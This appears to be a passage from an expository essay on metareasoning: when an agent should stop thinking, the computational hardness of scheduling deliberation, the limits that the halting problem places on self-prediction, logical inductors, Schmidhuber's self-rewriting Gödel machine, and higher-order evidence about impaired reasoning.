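The second-by-second check works because each second of thought adds less than the one before. It assumes that the agent can evaluate a computation as if it were the last one before acting. Russell and Wefald call this the single-step assumption in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. Their Othello program used it to choose which lines of play to examine. The program soundly beat a standard search program that judged positions in the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions. However, they also showed that the assumption does not hold in general.

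Callaway and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. An emergency manager has to decide whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. Evacuating carries a loss of 1, and failing to evacuate a city that is badly hit carries a loss of 20. Her initial probability of a bad hit is 0.1, so not evacuating has an expected loss of 2, and she would evacuate if she decided now. Before deciding, she can run weather simulations, each of which predicts a hit or a miss. Her initial belief counts as much as one simulation, so a first predicted miss halves the probability to 0.05 and a second lowers it to about 0.033.

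After one miss, the expected cost of staying is 20 × 0.05 = 1, the same as the cost of evacuating. After a hit she evacuates anyway, so a single simulation gains her nothing. After two misses, the expected cost of staying is 0.67, which is 0.33 less than evacuating. The chance of two misses is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the pair of simulations is worth about 0.285 on average.

Suppose now that each simulation has a cost of 0.05. (In the original, simulations have no cost, but the manager's time is limited.) If she looks one step ahead, she finds that a simulation is worth −0.05 and orders the evacuation. If she looks two steps ahead, she runs one simulation, then another only if the first predicts a miss, for an average net gain of 0.19.

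Looking two steps ahead doesn't always solve the problem. If the loss from failing to evacuate were 30 instead of 20, even two simulations would gain her nothing, and she would need three. In each case she has a false belief about herself. She values the next simulation as if she had to act immediately after it, although she could run more.

### Why exact metareasoning is hard

The manager could avoid this mistake by considering every possible sequence of simulations and what she would do after each result. With many cities and many simulations, that would take far longer than running the simulations. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), asked whether there was a shortcut. They studied three problems that most metareasoning systems would have to solve in some form, and found all of them hard.

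In the first example, a newspaper company has from midnight until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. It has an anytime algorithm for the routes and knows exactly how much any amount of computing time would save in each city. In those five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it could save 4 by spending all six on the third. So the company can't build the six-hour schedule by adding an hour to the five-hour one.

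Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best way to divide limited computing time among tasks is NP-complete. A proposed schedule is quick to check, but nobody knows a method for finding the best one that stays fast on every large case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Their proof starts from the knapsack problem, which involves packing the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. They turn each item into a computing task that produces nothing for a number of steps equal to the item's weight and then improves steadily until it reaches the item's value. Like the packer choosing items, the planner has to choose which tasks to spend time on, knowing that each one starts with an unproductive stretch.

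The difficulty comes from the flat start, when the first steps bring no improvement. A fast method would exist if every task gave diminishing returns from the first step, as in our worked example. But real algorithms often have a set-up phase during which the answer doesn't improve, and some stall and then improve again when they switch to another technique. The tornado simulations also start flat, because the first one gains nothing.

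The company in this example knows its budget and what every hour of computing will achieve. So the theorem shows that even when an agent's beliefs about its computational limits are correct, using them optimally can take too much computation.

The second problem adds uncertainty. A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, or not dig at all. Each site has a test that takes two or three units of time, and the robot has five. Its best policy is to test for silver first, then for gold if the result is positive and for copper if it isn't. By our arithmetic, this raises its expected utility from 1.5 without tests to about 2.28. The same mathematics applies if the tests are computations instead of physical measurements. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that even finding the right first step is NP-hard (at least as hard as an NP-complete problem). This is true even if the agent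 can examine each option only once, and even if every result is worth −1, 0 or 1.

In the third problem, an agent has a limited number of tests to find out what state the world is in. The problem is NP-hard under a natural restriction and PSPACE-hard in general. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Most computer scientists think its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

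These results concern worst cases, and they make it very unlikely that any metareasoner is always both fast and optimal. They don't rule out a method that usually finds a good schedule, or one that is fast when the numbers are small, a possibility Conitzer and Sandholm say their first proof leaves open.

### Learning when to think

Most of the work of deciding whether to compute further can be done in advance. Callaway and his colleagues observed that the gain from further computing usually lies between the gain from one more computation and the gain from knowing everything relevant, both of which are easier to estimate. Their method estimates the value of a computation as a weighted average of such figures, minus a multiple of a penalty for performing it. A training program finds the weights by trying different settings on many practice problems.

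In a simple test of when to stop, the agent could take up to 29 noisy samples before predicting one of two outcomes. The learned rule came within 5.2% of the best possible score at every penalty per sample tested. It beat the one-step rule by 7% to 36% wherever the best policy took more than one sample. In a harder test, the agent had to divide its samples among two to five options. The learned rule scored 0.654 out of a possible 0.660, compared with 0.60 for the one-step rule and 0.20 for an agent that always used all its samples.

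They also checked whether the rule's benefit justified the time it took. In a simulated emergency with 24 hours to go and 10 or 30 cities at risk, choosing the next simulation took one to three milliseconds, while running it took at least 15 minutes. Even assuming that choosing took much longer, the manager could run at most one fewer simulation with the rule, and still made better evacuation decisions than by spreading simulations evenly. The trade-off would be less favourable with fast simulations.

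These were small problems, and Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the agent has an exact model of its own computation, which is an unusual advantage. In the tornado example, the manager knows exactly how likely each simulation is to change her mind, and by how much.

In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) trained a neural network to supervise a planning program. The network learns by trial and error when further planning is worthwhile, so nobody has to supply a performance profile. At each step, it chooses whether the program should plan further or the agent should take the next action in the current plan. It can also adjust a setting that trades plan quality against planning speed. Its inputs describe the agent's situation, the problem and the state of the planner. For example, they can include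 the size of the planner's latest revision, which gives some indication of whether more planning will help.

Earlier systems of this kind mostly planned once, at the start. The new one can plan, act for a while and plan again, so it must also choose where to plan. In one test, a simulated robot crosses an area with patches of radiation, which it absorbs both while planning and while moving. In the illustrated run, the robot planned briefly at the start, moved to a safer spot and planned there for longer. It then planned only once more on a journey of 80 steps.

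Budd and his colleagues trained the network on 10,000 generated problems and tested it on 1,000 new ones. They measured excess cost, the cost beyond that of an ideal plan that took no time to produce. In the radiation test, a one-step controller had 2.4 times the new system's excess cost, and a learned controller that could plan only at the start had 2.9 times. The one-step controller could account for the radiation where the robot stood, but not for the chance to plan at lower cost a few steps later.

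In the other test, a vehicle heads for one of two finish lines, and an obstacle may block the nearer one. The vehicle can find out only by going there, so it does best to make a simple plan first and work out the longer route only if the nearer line is blocked. On average, excess cost was 37% higher than the new system's for the one-step controller, 30% higher for the controller that planned only at the start, and 51% higher for the best fixed ratio of planning to acting.

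The researchers designed both tests to bring out the advantages of planning along the way, so the margins may be smaller elsewhere. The scores also count the planner's time but not the time the network takes to choose, although a trained network takes little time to run. The network only decides whether to follow the planner's route or keep planning, so it can't send the robot to a place just because planning would take less time there.

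The new system doesn't need the exact self-model that Callaway and his colleagues assumed, but it depends on training problems that resemble the ones the agent will meet. Budd and colleagues assume that such problems are available and that the planner has an accurate model of its surroundings.

### Deciding how long to decide

In the worked example, we assumed that finding the best stopping time took no time. Suppose it takes the agent half a second. At 2 points a second, the agent loses 1 point. An agent that skipped the calculation and always thought for 15 seconds would get 47.7, only about 0.1 below the best possible, so the calculation isn't worth doing. But the agent can find this out only by comparing the two policies, which also takes time. Then it needs to decide whether the comparison is worth making, and so on.

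Economists have worried about this regress for decades. John Conlisk discussed it in a 1996 survey of bounded rationality, and Barton Lipman had proposed a solution in 1991. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates it with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. At the lowest level, her options are amounts of money. But she can also choose among methods for working out the amount, and then among ways of choosing a method. Each level seems to improve the description of her problem for the same reason as the last, so there is no obvious place to stop.

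It may be unclear which of the problems in the regress a person really faces. If she faces all of them together, they may have no joint solution. Even if they have one, a person with limited time could hardly be expected to find it, because the work needed to solve each level grows quickly while the benefit of adding levels soon shrinks.

The philosopher Jon Elster answered that at some level she should stop deliberating and do something good enough. Thorstad objects that what she does without deliberating may not be good enough. She may also need to deliberate about how high to set that standard.

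### A policy fixed in advance

Under Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, the designer makes the decision by choosing the program that the agent runs. If the program always thinks for 16 seconds, the agent never has to decide how long to think, so the regress doesn't start.

The designer now has to decide how long to spend looking for a good program, but she spends that time once and benefits from it every time the program is used. Suppose we deduct the same 2 points for each second of her time, or 7,200 points for an hour, and that an hour's work leads to a stopping time that gains 5 points per problem over her first guess. The gains make up for the deduction after 1,440 problems. She may well have chosen to spend an hour without much thought, but if the agent will face a million problems, it hardly matters whether she should have spent two. The learned controllers have the same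 advantage, since they are trained before the agent has to act.

I think this is the most useful of the replies for anyone building an agent, although it only reduces the computation the regress takes and doesn't remove the regress. Like the capped chess program, the agent may need no beliefs about its limits, but its designer has to know how fast its machine runs, how its answers improve with time and which problems it will meet. If she is wrong about any of these, or if they change, an agent with a fixed stopping time can't detect this. She can let the agent use its clock or the progress of its planning to decide when to stop, but then it needs accurate readings of whichever it uses.

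### A level at which nothing changes

Lipman's more ambitious reply, as Thorstad describes it, is to keep adding levels to the decision problem, usually uncountably many, and prove that the series converges. The limit already includes every option for acting, thinking, thinking about how to think and so on, so it is a fixed point, meaning that adding another level leaves it unchanged. The agent should take the best option at the limit, and that option determines what is rational at every lower level. For example, if the best option is to take the first satisfactory hotel room, it is rational to book the room this rule selects and irrational to think further about how to choose.

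This answers the worry that the idea of an optimal amount of thought is incoherent. If the limit exists and has a best option, there is a fact about how long the agent should think, even after counting all the time and effort spent deciding. Such results may need strong conditions, though. According to Thorstad, a solution exists in related work by Philippe Mongin only if the agent's deliberation leads to the same action whatever the state of the world. Such an agent would ignore its evidence.

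The reply also assumes a great deal of self-knowledge. To use the limit as a guide, an agent would need a complete list of its own ways of thinking at every level, including what resources each would use and where it would lead. A limited agent has no such list. Thorstad objects that a problem with infinitely many levels doesn't look much like one such an agent faces. So Lipman's construction is better treated as a standard a theorist could use to judge the agent from outside.

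### Dividing time between levels

Horvitz and Breese let the agent reason about its own reasoning, but the top level of that reasoning takes a known amount of time. They divide the total time into three parts: t_e for carrying out a solution, t_m for planning how to solve the problem, and t_mm for working out how to divide time between the other two.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a search takes 100 seconds without planning and 100/(1 + t_m) seconds after t_m seconds of planning. The agent wants to minimise the total time, t_m + 100/(1 + t_m). It should plan until another second of planning saves only one second of searching, which happens when 100/(1 + t_m)² = 1, or t_m = 9. The search then takes 10 seconds, so the total is 19 seconds instead of 100. The agent could work out how long to plan by putting a few numbers into a ready-made formula. If that always takes half a second, the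 total is 19.5 seconds.

t_mm is the same whatever the answer, so it doesn't affect the best division of the remaining time. It affects only whether the agent should use the formula at all. Here it should, because using the formula takes half a second and saves 80. Horvitz's dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, reports that using some valuable computing time to decide how best to solve a problem can be worthwhile in practice too.

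The regress stops here because the last calculation takes so little time that the agent needn't ask whether to do it. For this to work, the agent must know that the time is small and constant. It must also know how fast its search runs and how much planning speeds up that search, which is a lot for an agent to know about itself. Horvitz and Breese mostly assume simple mathematical forms for these relationships and leave measuring the constants to a companion paper. If the agent first had to work out which formula suited its problem, the top-level calculation would no longer take a fixed amount of time, and the agent would again have to decide how long to spend on it.

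### Judging each level separately

Thorstad's own reply is that the levels don't need a joint solution. We can ask whether an action is the best available, whether a way of deliberating is the best available, and whether the choice of that way was the best available, and answer each question separately. An agent faces only the levels at which it has options, which for people are probably just the first few. At the twelfth level, it may be best to do nothing, because any deliberation there would take too much effort and be too unreliable.

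In our worked example, the agent stops after 16.1 seconds with an answer worth 80. On Thorstad's view, the decision to stop was right, but the answer still falls short of the best one available. We don't have to call the answer rational just because a sensible procedure led to it.

He illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. They have reasoned badly, but they may have been right to reason quickly, because checking every quick answer would take too much effort. Any sensible policy for when to check will let some mistakes through.

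This deals with the philosophical problem of what standard to apply and explains why the agent can act well without first solving infinitely many problems. But it gives little help to an agent deciding how long to think. To judge that a way of deliberating is the best available, someone still has to know how much time and computation it takes and how often it goes wrong.

The agent may not have to represent any of that. Thorstad points to research suggesting that people control much of their thinking by responding to feelings, such as a sense that an answer came too easily, rather than by forming beliefs about their own minds. Suppose a person's quick answers are wrong 5% of the time, each mistake loses her 10 points, and checking takes away 1 point but always finds the mistake. Trusting a quick answer loses her half a point on average, so she shouldn't check. But if 30% of the answers that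 make her uneasy are wrong, trusting one of those loses her 3 points on average, so she should check it. She can follow this policy without knowing any of the percentages, but it works only because she feels uneasy more often when she is wrong. If she felt uneasy equally often about right and wrong answers, only 5% of the uneasy answers would be wrong, and checking them would lose more points than it saved on average.

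## What an agent cannot work out about itself in advance

An agent can get indirect evidence about its own computation from unease, a clock or a performance profile. Its own program is a more direct source. The program and its input determine how long a deterministic computation will run, so an agent can sometimes work out its running time by studying its code. But a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936 implies that no procedure can do this for every program.

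### Why no procedure forecasts every running time

Suppose a program, the forecaster, takes any program and input and always outputs the correct number of steps that program will take, or "never" if it will run forever. The forecaster would solve the halting problem, which is to decide for any program and input whether the program eventually stops, because any output other than "never" means that it does. So to show that no such forecaster exists, we only need to show that no program solves the halting problem.

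1. Suppose a program H solves it. Given a program p and an input x, H always reports correctly whether p stops on x.
2. We use H to write another program, C. Given the text of a program p, C asks H whether p stops when its input is its own text. If H answers yes, C loops forever. If H answers no, C stops.
3. We now run C on its own text. If H answers that C will stop, C loops forever. If H answers that C will loop forever, C stops. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

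Allowing the forecaster to overestimate doesn't help. Suppose it always gave a number of steps that was never too low for a program that stops, although it might be a million times too high. We could run the program for that many steps, and if it was still running, we would know that it would never stop. That would solve the halting problem too, so no procedure can give a safe upper bound for every program.

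Suppose that before starting work, an agent asks a forecaster how long it will run, then runs for one second longer than the forecast. If the forecast is 40 seconds, it runs for 41. Such an agent is possible whenever the forecaster is a program, because the agent can contain a copy of its own text and submit it to the forecaster. The forecaster must then give a false answer or none at all. The same argument applies to an agent that forecasts its own running time.

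Few agents would deliberately defy a forecast of their own running time, but a sensible agent can still make the forecast wrong by acting on it. Suppose an agent has a deadline of 45 seconds. If the forecast is 20 seconds, it has time to spare, so it checks its work and takes 40. If the forecast is 40 seconds, it decides that is too close to the deadline, skips the check and takes 20. Both forecasts are wrong, but a forecast of "between 20 and 40 seconds" would be right.

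The problem comes from how the agent reacts to the forecast. If it always works for 10 seconds plus half the forecast, a forecast of 20 seconds is correct. Even the perverse agent has a correct forecast if something stops it after 60 seconds, because when given a forecast of 60 seconds, it tries to work for 61 and is stopped at 60.

### Predicting one's own decisions

*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) applies these ideas to decisions. It treats a decider as a program that takes a description of a problem and answers yes or no, or never answers. Turing's argument shows that no procedure can predict what every decider will decide on every problem, or even whether it will decide.

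This assumes that deciders can take as long as they like. Real ones have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders with a time limit, T, and counts a missing answer at the deadline as a no. His example is a dog that must fight if it hasn't decided to flee by a certain point. With a time limit, anyone can predict the decision by simulating the decider until the deadline. Lloyd asks whether a general method of prediction could be faster than the deciders.

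He uses an argument that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Suppose we number all the deciders and all the problems and put every decision in a table, which might begin like this.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Decider 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Decider 3 | No | Yes | **No** |

The diagonal, in bold, reads yes, yes, no. Reversing each entry gives no, no, yes. A decider with those answers would differ from decider 1 on problem 1, from decider 2 on problem 2, and so on, so it could not be in the table.

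Now suppose some method can work out any entry within the time limit. We can use it to build a new decider, G. Given problem k, G works out what decider k would decide about problem k and gives the opposite answer. If we ignore the few extra steps this takes, G also answers within the limit, so it must be somewhere in the table, say in row 7. On problem 7, G works out its own answer and then gives the opposite one, which is impossible. So no method can predict every decision within the time limit. (Hartmanis and Stearns showed that the reversed diagonal can be computed in a time proportional to T².)

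Lloyd gets a similar result for a decider that answers questions about itself. He concludes that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself".

The proof shows only that a method covering every decider must be slower on some decisions. It doesn't establish how many, or whether any of them matter. This is weaker than his claim that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must put in at least as much computation as we do "on average".

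Lloyd also gives a counterexample to the broader claim. He used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew all along what he would order. She only needed a method that worked for him at that restaurant, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

Astronomers can predict the orbit of a gas planet without following its molecules, but many processes may have no such shortcut. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) conjecture that a machine able to run any program can reproduce the output of most programs only through some form of step-by-step simulation. They tried several ways of making "most" and "simulation" precise but could not settle the conjecture. So we don't know whether a typical agent could predict its own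 decisions without simulating the steps that lead to them.

An agent planning its time may not need to predict what its answer will be. Lloyd's question asks both whether the decider will answer within the time limit and what the answer will be, and an agent can often know the first without the second. For example, a student may know that a long division takes her about a minute, even though she has to do it to find the answer.

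### What the proofs leave open

Turing's theorem is about procedures that must work for every program. An agent has to forecast only itself, on the problems it actually meets.

The simplest way for an agent to know an upper bound on its running time is to have a step counter. If a counter stops a program after a million steps, the program can know, without analysing its own code, that it will take at most a million steps. Likewise, a language-model agent can know that it will write at most 50,000 tokens if its harness cuts it off there.

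Some kinds of program also have provable bounds on how much work they do. For example, insertion sort, which puts a list in order by comparing items two at a time, never needs more than n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for a list of n items, or 499,500 for a list of 1,000. It finishes far sooner if the list is already nearly in order.

An agent could search for proofs about how long programs will take to run while it works on a problem. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an algorithm by Marcus Hutter that looks for programs with provable time bounds and spends most of its time running the one with the best bound so far. It is almost as fast as the fastest program that provably solves the problem, apart from a delay that doesn't depend on the particular input but may be enormous.

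Forecasts can also be good without always being right. According to Lloyd, any algorithm that predicts whether programs will stop must fail on some fraction of them, but better algorithms can make that fraction smaller. An honest forecaster can also answer "I don't know". Lloyd cites evidence that, in a certain sense, few short programs run for a very long time and then stop. Finding out how good a real agent's forecasts are requires measuring them.

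An agent that knows an upper bound on its running time may still know little about what it will have achieved by then. For example, a program might have an hour to search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It can know that it will stop within the hour, but not whether it will have found a counterexample. It can find out by running for the hour, and by Lloyd's argument, no general method answers every question of this kind sooner.

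So a cap can make an agent's budget estimate exact without telling it how much computation the problem needs or whether it will succeed.

### Giving odds on a computation

An agent that can't calculate how a computation will turn out may still be able to give odds on it. Savage's bet on a digit of π showed that standard probability theory doesn't allow for this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that does give such odds. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will do and about its own probabilities, and revises them every day while a slow theorem prover supplies it with proved statements. The aim is for the probabilities to become accurate long before the proofs arrive.

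Garrabrant and colleagues define reasonable odds by treating each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.7 means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 70 cents. If the reasoner priced a statement at 40 cents and its negation at 30, a trader could buy both for 70 cents and be sure of getting $1 back. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trading strategy can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. A strategy is efficient if a computer can work out each day's trades in a time that grows only as a power of the number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard and prove that any reasoner meeting it has many other good properties.

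A logical inductor can learn to predict the answers to some cases of the halting problem. Suppose that the nth program in a list counts to 2^(2^n) and then stops. The tenth program would have to count past 10^308, so no computer could finish running it, but the rule that generates the list is short. On day n, a logical inductor assigns a probability to "the nth program stops", and this probability approaches 1 as n grows. For a list of programs that provably never stop, the probability approaches 0.

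There are also programs that never stop, even though the theorem prover's axioms are too weak to prove it. A logical inductor can't become certain that they run forever, but it learns to assign a low probability to their stopping within any number of steps that a program can calculate from n, however fast that number grows.

None of this contradicts Turing's proof that no procedure is right about every program, because a logical inductor can be wrong about any particular program on any particular day. Its guarantees apply to whole lists that an efficient rule can generate. Where it can find no pattern, it uses frequencies. For example, if there is no quick way to predict the distant digits of π, it learns to give each one about a 10% probability of being a 7.

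### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

A logical inductor also assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, such as "my probability for this claim on day n is above 0.7" for each day n. It learns to give the true ones a probability near 1 and the false ones a probability near 0, except on days when the inductor's probability for the claim is very close to 0.7.

An agent that checks its work when it has time to spare can have trouble predicting its own running time. Suppose it faces a series of problems and uses a logical inductor to estimate the probability that it will finish each one in 20 seconds. If the probability is at least 0.5, the agent checks its work and takes 40 seconds; otherwise, it skips the check and takes 20. So the agent finishes in 20 seconds exactly when the inductor gives that outcome a probability below 0.5.

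Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for statements like this, the probability converges to the threshold, here 0.5, and gets so close that no efficient trader can predict which side it will be on. If it were predictably below 0.5, the statements would usually be true, and traders would profit by buying them until the price rose. The proof requires traders to change their bids gradually as the price changes, because there might be no stable price if they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents.

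A probabilistic forecast avoids the contradiction that made the running-time forecaster fail, but it doesn't help the agent much. The best available forecast is a probability of 0.5, which leaves the agent unable to tell whether it will need 20 seconds or 40. To plan with more confidence, the agent would have to change how it reacts to the forecast.

Logical inductors also come to trust their later beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the limit, a logical inductor's probability for a statement equals the probability it expects to give on any later day it can specify. This is like the rule for the intensive-care assistant, whose possible later probabilities had to average out to its current one. Supposing that it will later give a statement more than 95%, a logical inductor now gives that statement at least about 95%.

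An agent that calculates the value of computation needs something like this trust in its later beliefs, because without it the agent would have no reason to go on thinking. The trust has sensible exceptions. For example, if a statement says that its own later probability will be below 0.5, and we suppose that the later probability is exactly 0.5, the statement is false. On that supposition, a logical inductor gives the statement a very low probability instead of adopting the later value of 0.5.

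### Guarantees without a date

All these guarantees hold only in the limit. If we set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to zero on day 23, it still meets the definition, because no trader can make unlimited profit from one bad day. So if an agent has to choose a treatment on day 23, the theorems don't guarantee that its beliefs that day will be any good.

It would help to know how long to wait. But Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, a day after which its probability will always be above, say, 99%. Their proof returns to the halting problem. Suppose that there were a program that could calculate such a day for any level of confidence. Given a statement, we could run two searches side by side:

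- The first looks for a proof of the statement.
- The second looks for a level of confidence, such as 99% or 99.9%, and a day after the one calculated for that level on which the probability is still no higher than the level.

If the statement is provable, the first search finds the proof, and the second finds nothing. If it isn't provable, its probability settles below 1, so the second search succeeds for some level close enough to 1. Either way, we would learn whether the statement is provable. No program can decide this for every statement in a theory strong enough to describe computations, so the program we supposed can't exist.

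A logical inductor gives an agent no usable estimate of how much computation it needs before its beliefs become reliable. It also cannot focus its computation on the statements that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does no metareasoning and is not meant for practical use. They suggest that a limited agent might one day consult a partly trained logical inductor about which mathematical facts are related to its problem, but they call the idea speculative.

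I think the work is valuable to an agent with limited time mainly because it shows that an agent can, in principle, have accurate beliefs about itself. Without it, someone might conclude from the paradoxes that an agent can't have any coherent beliefs about its own reasoning.

### A machine that proves things about itself

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for an agent that rewrites its own code when it finds a proof that the change would be worth making. Its starting program has one part that deals with the outside world, perhaps not very well, and another that searches for such proofs. A rewrite may replace any of the machine's software, including the part that searches for proofs.

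For this to work, the machine needs axioms that describe how each instruction changes its memory, how long each instruction takes, its starting program, its goal and how the environment may behave. The hardware also counts the time steps so far.

Schmidhuber's machine has trouble reading its own state because some of that state changes during the reading. His solution is to attach a time to each observation and prevent the machine from reading anything that the reading would alter. In his example, the machine starts to read four bits at step 7,770,000 and gets a statement about their values at step 7,775,555. It uses the 5,555 steps in between to check that the bits are safe to read and to get an accurate time. The robot in step logic had a similar problem with its figure for the time remaining.

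Before making a change, the machine must prove that making it then has higher expected utility than continuing to search. Continuing might lead to a better change, so the comparison already includes every later change and the time needed to find it. Schmidhuber concludes that any change the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that it is better than waiting for an alternative. He also argues that this merges all the levels of reasoning about reasoning into one, which would resolve the regress in which deciding how to compute itself takes computation.

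The machine only has to prove which of two options is better, which can be much easier than working out exactly how long anything will take. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can easily prove that it should leave now and settle the details on the way.

The machine looks for proofs with a method based on Leonid Levin's universal search, which doesn't need to know how long each attempt will take but may take a very long time. The search runs in rounds, each twice as long as the last, and divides each round's time among many proof-finding programs according to weights fixed in advance. If a program has a weight of one in a thousand and needs a million steps, it gets them once a round is at least a billion steps long.

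The theorem applies only to changes that a Gödel machine makes, and it may make none, because a proof that a change is useful may not exist or the machine may not find it in time. Schmidhuber replies that if nobody can prove that a change is useful, people can't do much about it either. But people often adopt a method without proof because it has worked in tests. A Gödel machine could do the same only if it could prove that relying on the tests was worthwhile.

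### What follows from a false axiom

Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't contradict one another. But consistent axioms can still be false, and a proof shows that a change will help in the real world only if the axioms it uses are true of the actual machine.

Suppose a machine has 100 seconds left and completes one task a second. It could rewrite itself to double its speed. According to its axioms, the rewrite takes 20 seconds, which would leave 80 seconds to complete 160 tasks instead of 100. The machine proves that the rewrite is better and starts it. But one axiom understates how long the memory takes to store data, and the rewrite really takes 60 seconds. That leaves 40 seconds, enough for 80 tasks, which is 20 fewer than the machine would have completed without the rewrite.

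The proof contains no mistake, so checking it again wouldn't reveal the problem. The axioms can also overstate how long a rewrite takes. If the rewrite takes 20 seconds but the axioms imply 60, the machine can't prove that the rewrite is worthwhile and misses the chance to complete 60 more tasks.

The machine might detect the false axiom by observing itself, but using that observation in its proofs would remove the guarantee that its changes are useful. Suppose the axioms imply that storing a number takes one step, and the machine measures three. The design lets it add such observations to its proofs as established facts, so it now has two contradictory statements. In standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so there is a proof that erasing the whole program would be useful, and another that it wouldn't. The machine acts on the first proof it finds that a change would be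 useful, whatever the change is.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that all physical hardware makes errors, and suggests that a realistic Gödel machine should treat statements about its hardware as probable instead of certain. If the axioms give a 99% chance that storing a number takes one step, one instance of it taking three steps doesn't contradict them, so the machine can keep reasoning from them.

The 99% still comes from the axioms. If the true figure is 30%, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is worth making, just as before. It can correct the figure only if its axioms treat it as uncertain and let the machine learn from what it observes. Even then, it has to interpret its observations with the hardware and software whose reliability is in question.

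## Responding to doubts about one's own reasoning

People also have to judge their own reasoning with faculties that may be faulty. Philosophers who study rational belief often discuss this problem using an example from Adam Elga. A pilot, alone in a small plane, works out that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airstrip. She feels clear-headed, but then she notices that her altimeter reads 10,825 feet. At that height she may have hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgment while the person still feels well. Philosophers ask how confident she should now be that she has enough fuel.

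Christensen (2010), in *Rational Reflection*, gives this version of the case and points out that the altitude is not direct evidence about the fuel. The altitude matters only because it bears on whether she reasoned well. Philosophers call such evidence higher-order evidence, as opposed to first-order evidence such as the fuel gauge reading and the distance to the airstrip.

### Deferring to expected reliability

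Suppose the pilot gets such calculations right 99% of the time when she is well and 50% of the time when she has hypoxia. The altimeter leads her to put the probability of hypoxia at 0.5. The probability that she got this calculation right is then

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745.

If she defers to her expected reliability, she adopts it as her credence (the probability she assigns) that she has enough fuel. If the probability of hypoxia is h, that credence is 0.99 − 0.49h. So if she is willing to fly on only when she is at least 95% sure of the fuel, she should turn back if the chance of hypoxia is above about 8%.

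This assumes that she had no view about the fuel before she calculated and that she is equally likely to err in either direction. If she was already 90% sure because she remembered filling the tank, the same calculation would raise her confidence to about 96%. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush, 2017) derives a general rule for revising a credence when the evidence about one's reliability is itself uncertain.

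Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, identifies two premises behind this kind of deference:

- **Bridge:** a person's credence in a claim should equal her expected reliability about it.
- **Independence:** she must work out her expected reliability without relying on the reasoning in question.

Schoenfield shows why the second premise is necessary by imagining a cocky pilot who accepts that pilots at his altitude are often wrong. But he calculates that he has enough fuel, takes that as a fact, and reasons that because his conclusion matches the fact, he must have got it right this time. With our figures, treating his answer as known to be true would lower his probability of hypoxia from 0.5 to about 0.34, because a healthy pilot is about twice as likely to be right. A pilot who had made a mistake could make the same argument and find it just as convincing.

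### Setting good reasons aside

Independence is demanding for someone who has reasoned well. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) imagines a volunteer who drinks a coffee and then gets a logic puzzle stating that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. She correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. Then she learns that the coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, while they feel normal and express extreme confidence. In fact, she is one of the 20% who are immune.

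Christensen thinks the subject should still become less confident in her answer. She has seen videos of other subjects insisting that they must be immune because their answers are obviously right, and she has no better grounds for saying so than they seemed to have. But the premises still entail her answer, and she sees this. To respond sensibly to the news about the drug, she must "bracket" some of her reasons, which means giving them less weight than they deserve.

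Evidence that one's reasoning is impaired can make earlier and later judgments disagree in a way that ordinary evidence against a belief does not. Suppose a scientist expects experimental results on Monday. On Sunday, she is confident that if the results come out a certain way, her theory is true, even if someone gives her a reasoning-impairing drug on Monday morning, because the drug has no effect on whether the theory is true. But if she gets those results on Monday and learns that she has been drugged, she should not be confident. If she learned instead that her instrument was faulty, her Sunday and Monday judgments would agree. Calculating the value of further thought assumes that later beliefs deserve trust, and in the drug case she can foresee that hers won't.

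Christensen concedes that she fails to believe what logic or her data support, and he calls evidence that forces this on her "rationally toxic". He reports that, of the people he has asked about the drug, some think she should be no more than 20% confident in her answer, some think she should stay fully confident, and others fall in between.

### Deferring to which answer?

If the pilot's expected reliability is 0.745, which answer should get that credence? The obvious choice is the one she reached. Schoenfield calls this J-calibrationism, for "judgment". (Calibration here is a rule about what to believe. Whether people's probabilities match how often they are right is a matter for measurement.)

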